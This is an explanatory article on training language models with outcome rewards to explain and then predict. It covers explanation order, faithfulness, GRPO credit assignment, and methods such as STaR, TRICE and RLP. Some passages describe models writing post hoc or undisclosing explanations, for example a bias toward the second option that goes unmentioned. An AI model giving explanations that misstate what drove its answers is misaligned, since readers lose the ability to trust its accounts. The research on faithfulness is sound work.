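# Training language models to explain and predict together

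## What does it mean to train a model to explain and predict together?

Training a language model to explain and predict together is a machine learning method in which the model writes out reasons, then gives an answer, and receives a reward that depends only on the answer's accuracy. The answer may be a number, a label, a verdict or the solution to a problem, as long as someone can compare it with a known correct value. The written reasons are the explanation, which researchers have also called a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought.

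The method is most appealing in fields where an answer is of little use without an explanation. A fact-checker who is told that a claim is false needs to know why before relying on that verdict. A psychologist with a program that accurately predicts human choices still wants to know why people make them. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern language models, often predict well but give little insight into the reasons. Training a model to explain and predict together is meant to provide both, without anyone having to write or grade explanations.

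### How a language model writes and learns

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of this process, in which the model takes its own output back in as input until it produces a special token that marks the end. Each token can therefore be influenced only by the text before it. For example, the words "most people dislike risk" can affect a number only if they come before it.

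The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which in present-day models are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model for a long time on text from the web, which teaches it to continue text of every sort. They then use shorter rounds of training to fit it to particular jobs, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which treat explanations very differently.

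In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) illustrate their work on risky choice with a problem that has two options. Option A pays $27 for certain. Option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. On average B pays 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70, which is $4.70 more than A, but nine times out of ten it pays $2 less. The model has to predict what share of people will choose B and write down why.

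In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the text the model should produce, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make each token of that text more probable, given the tokens before it. Suppose 70% of people take B. The target text is then "70", and the model learns to write "70" but not to give a reason. To teach reasons this way, somebody has to write them for thousands of gambles, and the model learns to imitate those writers. The procedure also compares tokens, not quantities, so it doesn't reward a model for favouring 69 over a number further from 70.

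Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several outputs for the same gamble, and a scoring rule assigns each a number called the reward. Training then uses a gradient (a calculation of how each parameter affects the expected score) to make the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. Here the scoring rule can use the quantity itself, so 69 scores almost as high as 70, and 20 scores much lower. When the score depends only on the prediction and not on the content of the explanation, it is called an outcome reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) describes this kind of training as standard for language models that reason before they answer, typically in domains where a computer can check the result.

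### The order of explanation and prediction

Write x for the question, y for the prediction and z for the explanation. A model that produces both has some joint probability for them, p(y, z | x), read as the probability of y and z given x. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it. One corresponds to predict-then-explain:

p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

The other corresponds to explain-then-predict:

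p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The two products are equal for any one joint distribution, but they describe quite different procedures for writing text. A model that predicts first writes "70" based only on the question, then adds a remark about average payoffs to go with it. Deleting the remark or replacing it with nonsense would not change the 70. A model that explains first samples its number conditioned on both the question and the remark, so a different remark can lead to a different number.

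The model doesn't have to use the explanation, because the term p(y | x, z) also includes the question x, and the model can predict y from x alone. The explanation is then post hoc, meaning that it plays no part in producing the prediction, even though the model writes it first. Some early systems prevented this by hiding the question from the part that made the prediction, which changes the second factor to p(y | z). Present-day language models generally allow it, because the question stays in the text while the model writes its answer.

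A third design, the joint model, trains one network on explanations and predictions at once. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes this as a single draw of both from p(z, y | x) with one shared set of parameters. "Joint" describes the training, not the order of the output, and the model still generates its tokens one at a time. If it writes the label first, it behaves in use like any other predict-first system, and its explanation cannot change the label. However, training it to explain may change parameters that it also uses to predict. A language model that uses the same parameters to write an explanation and then an answer is a joint model that explains first.

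### When people wrote the explanations

Both orders were in use before outcome rewards were applied to them. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and paid more than 6,000 crowd workers to explain the labels. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. Workers had to highlight the words that mattered before writing, and the researchers sent back the 11% of explanations that only filled in a template. The error rate in a hand-graded sample of 1,000 was still 9.62%. The workers saw the correct label before they began, so the human explanations that models later imitated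 were justifications of a known answer.

One of their experiments suggested the effort was worthwhile, because explanations were much harder than labels to get right from accidental word patterns. A network given only the second sentence of each pair had no way to determine how the two sentences were related, but it used such patterns to predict 66% of the labels correctly. A similar network given the same input produced correct explanations less than 7% of the time.

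Camburu and colleagues then built models in both orders and graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

(Attention is a component that lets a network look back at individual words of its input.) They concluded that explaining first lowers accuracy a little but gives more confidence that a correct label comes for the right reasons. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they picked the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the explain-first models for how well they fitted human explanations, and some of the gap must come from that choice. The design of the explain-first models is a stronger argument, because the network that chose the label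 received only the explanation as input and had to base the label on it.

Two years later, Narang and colleagues showed that this didn't require a specially designed model. They fine-tuned T5, a general pretrained model, to write the label followed by the reason when the input began with the word "explain". For a film review, the output might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model could also learn from data in which only some examples had explanations. Writing the label before the explanation became a common pattern for joint models.

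By then researchers were arguing about how the order affects faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, favoured designs that tie explanation and prediction together, such as explain-then-predict, where the explanation is intrinsic to the model. They worried that a separate explainer, working after the prediction is made, can give fluent reasons that persuade users an unreliable model is reliable.

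*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) criticizes the strict explain-first pipeline, in which the predictor is given only the explanation. Such a pipeline is faithful by construction, as other researchers had described it, only if the explanation contains everything needed for the answer, and good human explanations often do not. For example, one question in the paper's data asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, which makes much less sense without the question. On one set of commonsense questions, a model given only the human explanations chose the right answer 84.84% of the time, compared with 90.42% when it was also given the question. On a harder version with five answer choices, the figures were 68.63%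 and 80.84%.

Their other, more fundamental objection is that it is odd to write a justification before deciding what to justify, so an explain-first model must already have guessed the label implicitly. On the easier set of commonsense questions, explanations from a joint model pointed to the correct answer 62.00% of the time, compared with 53.47% for explanations from a model that had never trained on labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues were also cautious about joint models, and quoted *WT5?!*'s own caveat that such a model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

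Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, added a practical argument for predicting first, which is that human explanations cost much more to collect than labels. A predict-first system can train its predictor on every labelled example and needs explanations only for its explainer, whereas an explain-first system needs explanations to train both parts. With a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, their predict-first model reached 90.81% accuracy and the explain-first model 83.87%. Even with all the explanations, the explain-first model trailed slightly, at 89.22%, partly because its predictor was trained on human explanations but was given clumsier machine-written ones in use. When they trained the predictor on machine-written explanations instead, accuracy rose to 90.34%.

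All of these results come from models that learned to explain by copying people. Training with an outcome reward needs no human explanations, so it largely removes the cost that Jang and Lukasiewicz identified. It also removes the mismatch, because the model is trained to predict from explanations that it wrote itself. The objection about implicit guessing still applies, because a model may determine its number before it writes the first word of the explanation, whatever the reward.

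### What the reward is supposed to do

The method's central claim is that explanations should improve without being graded, because the predictions depend on them. Zhu and colleagues tested this on thousands of gambles with recorded human choices. They instructed the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then give percentages for the two options. They argue that rewarding the model for those percentages gives it an incentive to produce useful reasoning. The older approach is to train a predictive model first and apply explanation techniques to it afterwards, which they consider promising but sometimes brittle.

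In the gamble above, we still assume that 70% of people take B. In one output, the model correctly computes the average as $31.70, notes that the usual loss is only $2, and predicts 66. In another, it misreads the 10% chance as 1%, gets an average of $23.42, and predicts 20. The first output gets a much higher score, so training makes its words more probable, without anyone having to read either explanation. If the model had given its number first, the explanation that followed could not have changed the score, so the score would not show which explanation was better.

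A third output might claim that people always choose the option with the largest possible prize, and predict 72. The rule is false, since it implies that everyone would buy lottery tickets. But 72 is closer to 70 than 66 is, so the false rule gets a higher reward than the correct calculation. The hope behind the method is that, over many gambles, a bad rule should make some of the model's predictions less accurate. For any single gamble, though, the reward favours whatever text came before a good number. Whether that text is a good explanation depends on what one means by "good".

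### Five properties of a good explanation

Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and convincing) and utility (whether it helps them do something). Even faithfulness does not behave as one quantity, since training models to score well on one measure of it did not consistently improve their scores on others. Five narrower properties are better for judging the effects of an outcome reward, because each has its own test and an explanation can have any one of them while lacking another.

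*Causal importance* is the degree to which the model's prediction depends on the explanation it wrote. Yu and colleagues define it as absent when, given the question, the explanation doesn't change the probability of the answer. They test for causal importance by cutting the explanation short and forcing the model to answer. If the model predicts 70 for the gamble both with its full explanation and with none of it, the explanation had no causal importance, even if its arithmetic was good.

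*Sufficiency* is the degree to which a reader can recover the prediction from the explanation alone. For Yu and colleagues, this means that the question should add nothing once the reader has the explanation. To test this, they remove any statement of the answer from the explanation, give the explanation to a second model with and without the question, and check whether its two answers agree. Suppose a model writes only "small downside, the usual pattern" and then predicts 70. Different words may well have led it to a different number, but a reader can't work out 70 from these words alone. The explanation may therefore be causally important, but it is insufficient. A full calculation that the model ignored would be sufficient but causally unimportant.

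*Soundness* concerns whether the reasons themselves are true, relevant and support the prediction. The rule about the largest prize is false, even though it may steer the model and may lead any reader to a high number. A sound reason can also be insufficient. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which is true and relevant. It explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" implies "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader who sees only the reason cannot tell which label it supports.

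*Disclosure* is whether the explanation mentions the factors that influenced the prediction. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, test it by inserting a word into the question and checking whether the answer changes. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. It first gave 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", it gave 93.8% to "outdoors". Its new explanation cited the sweeping but didn't mention "greyish".

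Siegel and colleagues distinguish disclosure from causal importance, which helps resolve some of the old dispute about order. An explanation can accurately describe what drove the answer whether it comes before or after it, but it can have causal importance only if it comes before. Even an explanation that affects the answer can fail to disclose what drove it. For example, a model might be biased towards whichever option comes second in the question. The bias leads it to write a paragraph in favour of B, which leads it to predict 70. Every statement in the paragraph is true, but if the two options are swapped, the model writes in favour of the sure $27 instead. The prediction depends on the explanation both times, yet neither explanation mentions the order of the options.

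A related test, called simulatability, asks whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this as its working definition of a faithful explanation. If the model attributes its 70 to the high average payoff, an observer should expect a lower number when the prize falls from $92 to $60 and the average payoff falls to $28.50. If the number doesn't change, the explanation misled the observer. Poor disclosure is a common cause of such failures, because an observer can't anticipate the effect of a factor that the explanation omits.

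*Usefulness to people* is whether an explanation helps its readers make better decisions. Suppose a bank is considering a savings account that replaces some of the interest with a prize draw. A sound and sufficient two-page calculation may help the product manager less than one remark that the usual loss is only $2. An unfaithful explanation can also affect the manager's decision by changing how much he or she trusts the predicted number, which can do harm when that number is wrong. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats usefulness as a separate training target. Its method trains a simulator on 21,000 real human decisions to predict what people will do after reading an explanation, and bases the reward on that forecast.

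An outcome reward measures none of the five properties. It affects soundness only through causal importance, because if the model's number does not depend on its explanation, true and false reasons earn the same reward.

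## How does a reward for the answer change the words of the explanation?

An outcome reward depends only on the prediction, but it can still make some explanations more probable. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise its average reward, and when the explanation comes before the prediction, that average depends partly on which explanations the model tends to write.

### Two terms in the gradient

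Let R(y) be the reward for prediction y. Given a question x, the model samples an explanation z with probability p(z | x), then a prediction with probability p(y | x, z). Its expected reward J is the average of R(y) over everything it might write:

J = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) · R(y)

The sum runs over every pair of explanation and prediction. To increase J, training follows its gradient, ∇J. No computer can add up the whole sum, because there are far too many possible explanations. But the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the gradient into an average over outputs that the model samples, which a computer can estimate:

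∇J = E[R(y) · ∇log p(z | x)] + E[R(y) · ∇log p(y | x, z)]

Here E[ ] means the average over sampled outputs. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two-term gradient.

The first term changes which explanations the model writes. Moving the parameters along ∇log p(z | x) makes the explanation z more probable, and the reward determines how far the parameters move. The second term changes how the model predicts a number from an explanation, by making the prediction y more probable after z.

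Let V(z) be the average reward of the predictions that follow explanation z. The first term then equals E[V(z) · ∇log p(z | x)]. In the earlier choice between a certain $27 (option A) and a 10% chance of $92 (option B), suppose the model's predictions receive an average reward of 0.90 after a correct calculation and 0.50 after it misreads the 10% as 1%. If the model writes each explanation half the time, its overall average reward is 0.70. Training then makes the correct calculation more probable and the misreading less probable.

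If the model ignores its explanation, V(z) is the same for every z and the first term averages to zero. The second term can cause this by teaching the model to write a good number after the misreading as well as after the calculation. As the two averages converge, the pressure to calculate correctly weakens.

### When the answer comes first

A predict-then-explain model samples y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). For each prediction, the probabilities of all the possible explanations add up to one, so they drop out of the expected reward:

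J = Σ p(y | x) · R(y)

The gradient formula still produces a term for the explanation, E[R(y) · ∇log p(z | x, y)], but this term equals zero. Once the model has written y, the reward is the same whatever explanation follows, so it factors out of the average over explanations. The remaining average is Σ p · ∇log p = Σ ∇p, the gradient of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero.

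For example, suppose the model has written "70" and then adds a remark about average payoffs half the time and a remark about lottery tickets the other half. The reward is the same either way. Each update makes the remark the model wrote more probable at the expense of the other. The updates are equal in size, so they cancel over many samples.

Explanations written after the answer can still change during training. The cancellation holds only on average, so chance can make one remark more common. More importantly, the model uses the same parameters to write the number and the remark, so training it to write better numbers also changes its remarks, in ways the reward doesn't control.

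Such side effects can be large. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) took a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 51.2% on a set of reasoning problems and trained it further to predict each next token of mathematical text directly. Its score fell to 10.7%. This was supervised training without an outcome reward, but the mechanism is the same: practice at one kind of output damaged another kind that depends on the same parameters.

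### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Developers rarely use the raw reward. With raw rewards, two outputs with rewards of 0.69 and 0.99 would both become more probable when sampled, just by different amounts. Subtracting the same constant, called a baseline, from every reward makes the updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to one. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

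An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the average reward of several outputs for the same question instead. Its advantage is entirely about how an output compares with its peers, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so developers often sample far more outputs per question than they would with the older method. GRPO works as follows:

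1. The model writes a group of outputs for one question, each with an explanation and a prediction. Dong and colleagues use groups of eight.
2. A scoring rule gives each prediction a reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
4. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage.
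5. The software adjusts the parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within limits.
6. The updated model writes new outputs for the next questions.

Suppose that 71% of people take option B, and that the reward is one minus the error. The model writes four outputs:

| Explanation | Prediction | Reward | Reward minus mean |
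|---|---|---|---|
| "B averages $31.70, but people dislike risk." | 0.40 | 0.69 | −0.155 |
| "B averages $31.70, which is $4.70 more than A." | 0.60 | 0.89 | +0.045 |
| "The usual loss is only $2. The payoffs are in dollars." | 0.70 | 0.99 | +0.145 |
| "People always choose the largest prize." | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.035 |

The mean reward is 0.845. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.110, gives final advantages of −1.41, +0.41, +1.32 and −0.32.

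The first output makes the correct statement that B averages $31.70 less probable, and the second makes it more probable. In the third, the pointless sentence about dollars gets the same credit as the useful remark before it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can penalize a small error as much as a large one. If the four predictions were 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the rewards would be 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99, and the first output would again get an advantage of −1.41, even though its error is now two points instead of 31. If all four rewards are equal, no output has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, discard such groups. They found this crucial both early in training, when accuracy is low, and late, when it is high.

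The limits in step 5 keep the model from changing too quickly. The software compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the output. With a limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage that started at 30% gets no further push from that output once it passes 36%. Standard GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This penalty acts directly on the wording of explanations, favouring wording that the reference model would have used. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues use it.

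GRPO's original formula also averages over the tokens within each output, so each token of a short output counts for more than each token of a long one. This disrupts the cancellation for explanations that follow the answer. Each token of a short explanation is reinforced more strongly after a good number, and penalized more strongly after a bad one, than each token of a long explanation. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries now average over all the tokens in the group. This reduces the distortion.

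### How one update moves a word

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives how a single update affects the choice of one token. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. When it samples token v with advantage A, the update changes the logit of v by η · A · (1 − p(v)) and the logit of every other token u by −η · A · p(u), where η is the step size and p is the token's probability.

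Suppose the model has written "most people will take the" and gives "sure" a 60% probability of being the next word, "gamble" 30% and "larger" 10%. It writes "gamble", and the full output gets an advantage of +0.145. After one update with η set to 1, far larger than in real training, the probability of "gamble" rises to about 34%, "sure" falls to about 56% and "larger" stays near 10%.

Training can reinforce a word only if the model sometimes produces it. When the advantages average to zero, Yao and colleagues' formula for the expected change in the logit of a word v reduces to η · p(v) · A(v), the learning rate times the word's probability times its advantage. The logit of a word with a probability of 50% is therefore expected to rise 500 times as fast as that of a word with a probability of 0.1% and the same positive advantage. The first few words of an explanation often determine its whole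 line of argument, so if the model almost never begins by working out the usual loss, training will mostly strengthen the best of the openings it already uses.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training has two stages. At first, tokens that are already common and fairly good gain probability at the expense of the rest. Once those tokens are close to certain, their probability grows more slowly. With long training, a better token can then overtake them, unless the first stage has made it so rare that the model no longer samples it.

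### The credit for a single sentence

When training gives every token in an output the same advantage, the credit for each token becomes much more precise when averaged over many outputs. Pang and Wang prove this for a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

At every point in an output, the model has some probability of going on to succeed. The true advantage of the next token is how much higher the expected reward is with that token than with the model's average continuation. The expected reward at any point is the probability of success from there, so the true advantage is the change in that probability when the token is added. The same holds for a sentence of many tokens.

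Suppose a prediction counts as a success if it is within five points of the true 71%:

| The model writes | Probability of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 40% | |
| "B averages $31.70." | 50% | +10 points |
| "The payoffs are in dollars." | 50% | 0 |
| "The usual loss is only $2." | 75% | +25 points |
| "70" | 100% | +25 points |

The changes add up to 60 points, which is the difference between this output's success and the 40% that the model achieves on average.

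GRPO never measures these changes. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it gives +0.60 to every token in this output, including the sentence about dollars. But half of the outputs that reach that sentence go on to fail, and in those it gets −0.40. Its average is therefore +0.10, which comes entirely from the helpful calculation before it. The other sentences the model might have written at that point also average +0.10, so on average GRPO doesn't favor the sentence about dollars over them. Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups, GRPO's average update matches this sentence-by-sentence credit except for an overall scale. The error from using a finite group is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many outputs.

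On average, the reward therefore makes an irrelevant sentence neither more nor less likely, unless a more helpful alternative displaces it, so the model isn't trained to remove harmless padding. The reward also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within a single output. Yao and colleagues observed models that wrote faulty code, noticed the problem and corrected it. GRPO reinforces the fault along with the correction, and only other outputs in which the same fault leads to failure can offset this.

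The credit a sentence gets also depends on the model writing it. Even a false sentence earns credit if it makes that model more likely to predict well, and true sentences that the model tends to misuse lose credit. Whether training ends up favoring sound reasons depends on the task and on the model's starting habits.

In Pang and Wang's experiments, how a model reasoned depended heavily on the task. They gave the model a short program that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for inputs that would produce it. The model could derive the inputs from the program's rules, which eliminates many candidates at once, or guess whole strings and check them one at a time. After training with an outcome reward, it derived its answers 85% of the time on puzzles like those in training. On the hardest new puzzles, where the input and output differ in length, it did so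 only 48% of the time across three runs, and its accuracy averaged 5.3%.

They then replaced half of the training puzzles with puzzles that had exactly one solution, which makes blind guessing far less likely to succeed. On the hardest puzzles, derivation rose to 93% and accuracy to 21.7%. The reward didn't depend on the reasoning in either case, but derivation had a bigger advantage over guessing in the second. This fits the theory but supports it only indirectly, because the experiment compared training tasks, not the credit that individual sentences received.

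### The explanation as a hidden variable

A second derivation starts from the correct answer. Suppose that only one prediction, y*, is correct. The model can reach it through many different explanations, so its total probability of being correct is a sum over all of them:

p(y* | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y* | x, z)

Statisticians call z a hidden or latent variable, because the training data contain the question and the answer but not the explanation that connects them. If the reward is 1 for y* and 0 for any other answer, this sum is also the expected reward.

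If training maximizes the logarithm of this sum, as is usual in statistics, the gradient weights each explanation by p(z | x, y*). This is the probability that the model wrote z, given that it went on to answer correctly. Bayes' rule gives its value as p(z | x) · p(y* | x, z) / p(y* | x). Suppose the model has three explanations for the gamble, and again count any prediction within five points as correct:

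| Explanation | How often the model writes it | How often it then succeeds | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 20% | 60% | 41% |
| "People avoid risk" | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| "People choose the largest prize" | 30% | 40% | 41% |

If the model then learned to write each explanation in proportion to its share of the successes, the false rule about prizes would rise from 30% to 41%, the same share as the calculation. After a second round, the calculation would rise to 58% and the rule would fall to 38%, because the calculation has a higher success rate. These figures assume that the success rates stay the same, but the model is also learning to give the correct answer after each explanation, so the false rule's success rate may catch up.

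In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few examples with explanations, then had it explain and answer thousands of questions. They kept the explanations that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. They point out that discarding the failures is approximately the same as following the reward gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. On a set of commonsense questions, the model reached 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly (73.0%). However, each question has five options, so a blind guess is correct 20% of the time, and the loop then keeps the accompanying explanation regardless of its quality.

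In this loop, the model also learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for an explanation that led to it, and removed the hint before training. This trained the model to explain before answering, using explanations it had written after seeing the answer. These explanations resemble the justifications that Camburu and colleagues collected from crowd workers who already knew the label.

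*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced TRICE, a method that aims to increase the total probability of the correct answer directly. TRICE stores one successful explanation for each question. In every round the model writes a new explanation, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored explanation. A hard question therefore still contributes to training after a failed attempt, whereas *STaR*'s loop tends to neglect it.

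TRICE can also learn from failures. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, a new correct explanation gets a weight of +0.1 and an incorrect one gets −0.9. After a failure, TRICE also trains on the stored explanation at full weight. GRPO would compute the same +0.1 and −0.9 as advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, from rewards of 1 and 0 with a mean of 0.9, so the two derivations lead to very similar updates. On school mathematics problems, TRICE outperformed both *STaR*'s method and fine-tuning on human-written explanations.

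Phan and colleagues assumed that the explanation fully determines the answer, since "a good rationale should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer". They counted a closing line such as "The answer is (a)" as part of the explanation, so an explanation can meet this condition by stating the answer, even if the reasons before it support a different one.

A method can also try to preserve the variety of successful explanations. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images. The model learns to write each explanation with a probability proportional to how well it fits the question and answer, as scored by a fixed model. In the example above, such a model would settle at 41%, 17% and 41%, whereas a model trained only to maximize its reward would keep shifting towards the explanation that succeeds most often.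 Their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a GRPO-trained one by 10.6%. Some of that gain may have come from another part of the method, which discards explanations that score too far below reference explanations from stronger models.

### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A reward of 0 or 1 requires checking the answer, which is difficult when a correct answer can take many forms. Several recent methods avoid this check by having the model write only the explanation. The software then appends the known answer, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to it. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gives the same average gradient as a reward of 0 or 1 if there is only one correct wording. The new reward is also less noisy. If an explanation leads to the correct answer 60% of the time, its reward is always 0.6 instead of varying between 0 and 1.

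These methods differ in how they train the step from explanation to answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the logarithm of the answer's probability as the reward, which in effect trains the model towards the known answer with full weight after every explanation. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. For example, if an explanation concludes that 7 apples remain when the known answer is 6, training with full weight teaches the model to write "6" anyway, and so to disregard its own explanation. Their method multiplies this part of the update by the probability of the known answer, which is close to zero after such an explanation. They suggest this may be why their method matches or beats training with a checker, while earlier methods that used logarithms did worse.

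*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary questions with long written answers. The model assigns a probability to every token of the known answer, and the method has to combine these into one reward. A simple average can mislead, because most tokens in a long answer are easy to predict. Suppose the model, with no explanation, gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05. A useful explanation changes them to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.15. The average falls from 0.68 to 0.65, although the explanation tripled the probability of the only difficult token. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together) rises from 0.37 to 0.50.

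Wang and colleagues found that the simple average could make training collapse, which they link to its tendency to reward trivial or empty explanations. Their alternatives use the geometric mean or give more weight to tokens that are hard for the model. They also subtract the reward for an empty explanation and set any negative result to zero. If every explanation in a group makes the known answer less probable than no explanation would, they all get zero, so training favors none of them.

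### Explanations that predict the next word

At every position in ordinary text, the next token serves as a known answer. Dong and colleagues use this to train a model with an outcome reward on unlabelled text. At a chosen position, the model explains what is likely to come next and then makes a guess, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on competition mathematics, at positions that a smaller model found hard to predict.

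On the hardest test positions, the trained model guessed 23.75% of tokens correctly. The original model guessed 20.43% correctly when it predicted directly, but only 1.41% when it explained first. Much of what the model learned was therefore probably how to do the unfamiliar task of explaining before predicting. The reward also doesn't compare the result with direct prediction, so a correct guess earns 1 whether or not the explanation helped.

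Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, build that comparison into the reward. For a next token w, the reward for explanation z is:

r = log p(w | text so far, z) − log p̄(w | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts w without an explanation. If the explanation raises the probability of w from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The average reward over the tokens that might come next is the amount by which the explanation improves the prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues apply the update only to the explanation's tokens, which leaves out the second term of the gradient. The predictions still change, because the network that writes the explanations also makes the predictions.

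Comparing each explanation's prediction with a direct prediction, made without an explanation, affects training less than the formula suggests. Like GRPO, *RLP* samples several explanations for each position and subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward. The direct prediction is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. If all the explanations make the prediction worse, the least harmful one still gets a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this by setting negative rewards to zero before comparing the explanations.

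Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested their method, *RLP*, on a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. They then gave the original model and the *RLP* model the same further training, which included supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and an outcome reward on mathematics problems. The *RLP* model then scored 42.5% and the original 39.3%, so its lead over the original shrank from 5.7 points to 3.2.

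## When does rewarding correct answers favour sound explanations?

An outcome reward reinforces whatever leads to correct answers, so it favours sound explanations only when they lead to them more often than unsound ones do. This depends on the task, the model and how easily bad reasoning can lead to a right answer.

### A theorem about sound explanations

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO raises the share of sound explanations if two premises hold. In the proof, an explanation must be logically accurate and complete, a slightly stricter standard than soundness. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

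Their main premise is that sound explanations lead to a correct answer with probability α, and unsound ones with a lower probability β. They expect this to hold because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives models strong logical habits. The other premise is that the group of outputs for each question is large enough to give a reliable average and contains both successes and failures.

Let p be the share of explanations that are sound. The average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it gives the average advantage of each kind of explanation, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

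Sound: α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

Unsound: β − μ = −p(α − β)

Because α is larger than β, sound explanations have a positive advantage and unsound ones a negative advantage. The division doesn't change the signs, so on average each update makes sound explanations more likely.

This result depends almost entirely on the premise that α is larger than β. If β were larger, the same equations would imply that GRPO makes sound explanations rarer. The proof applies to any feature of an explanation that is associated with correct answers, not only logical soundness. Wen and colleagues reuse it with "long" and "short" in place of "sound" and "unsound" to explain why models write longer explanations as training goes on.

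### The number of possible answers

Suppose that 40% of a model's explanations are sound and that these lead to a correct answer 90% of the time. The effect of the reward then depends on how often the other 60% succeed:

| Task | Success rate of unsound explanations | Correct answers that have sound explanations | Advantage of sound | Advantage of unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 2% | 97% | +0.53 | −0.35 |
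| Two options | 50% | 55% | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| Shortcut available | 95% | 39% | −0.03 | +0.02 |

In the first row, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.372. Sound explanations contribute 0.36 of this, or 97%, and their advantage is 0.9 − 0.372 = 0.53.

A model with a worthless explanation that guesses evenly among n possible answers is right 1/n of the time, so a 2% success rate corresponds to 50 possible answers and a 50% rate to a true-or-false question. With two options, the reward still favours sound explanations, but less than half as strongly as with 50, and 45% of the correct answers follow unsound explanations.

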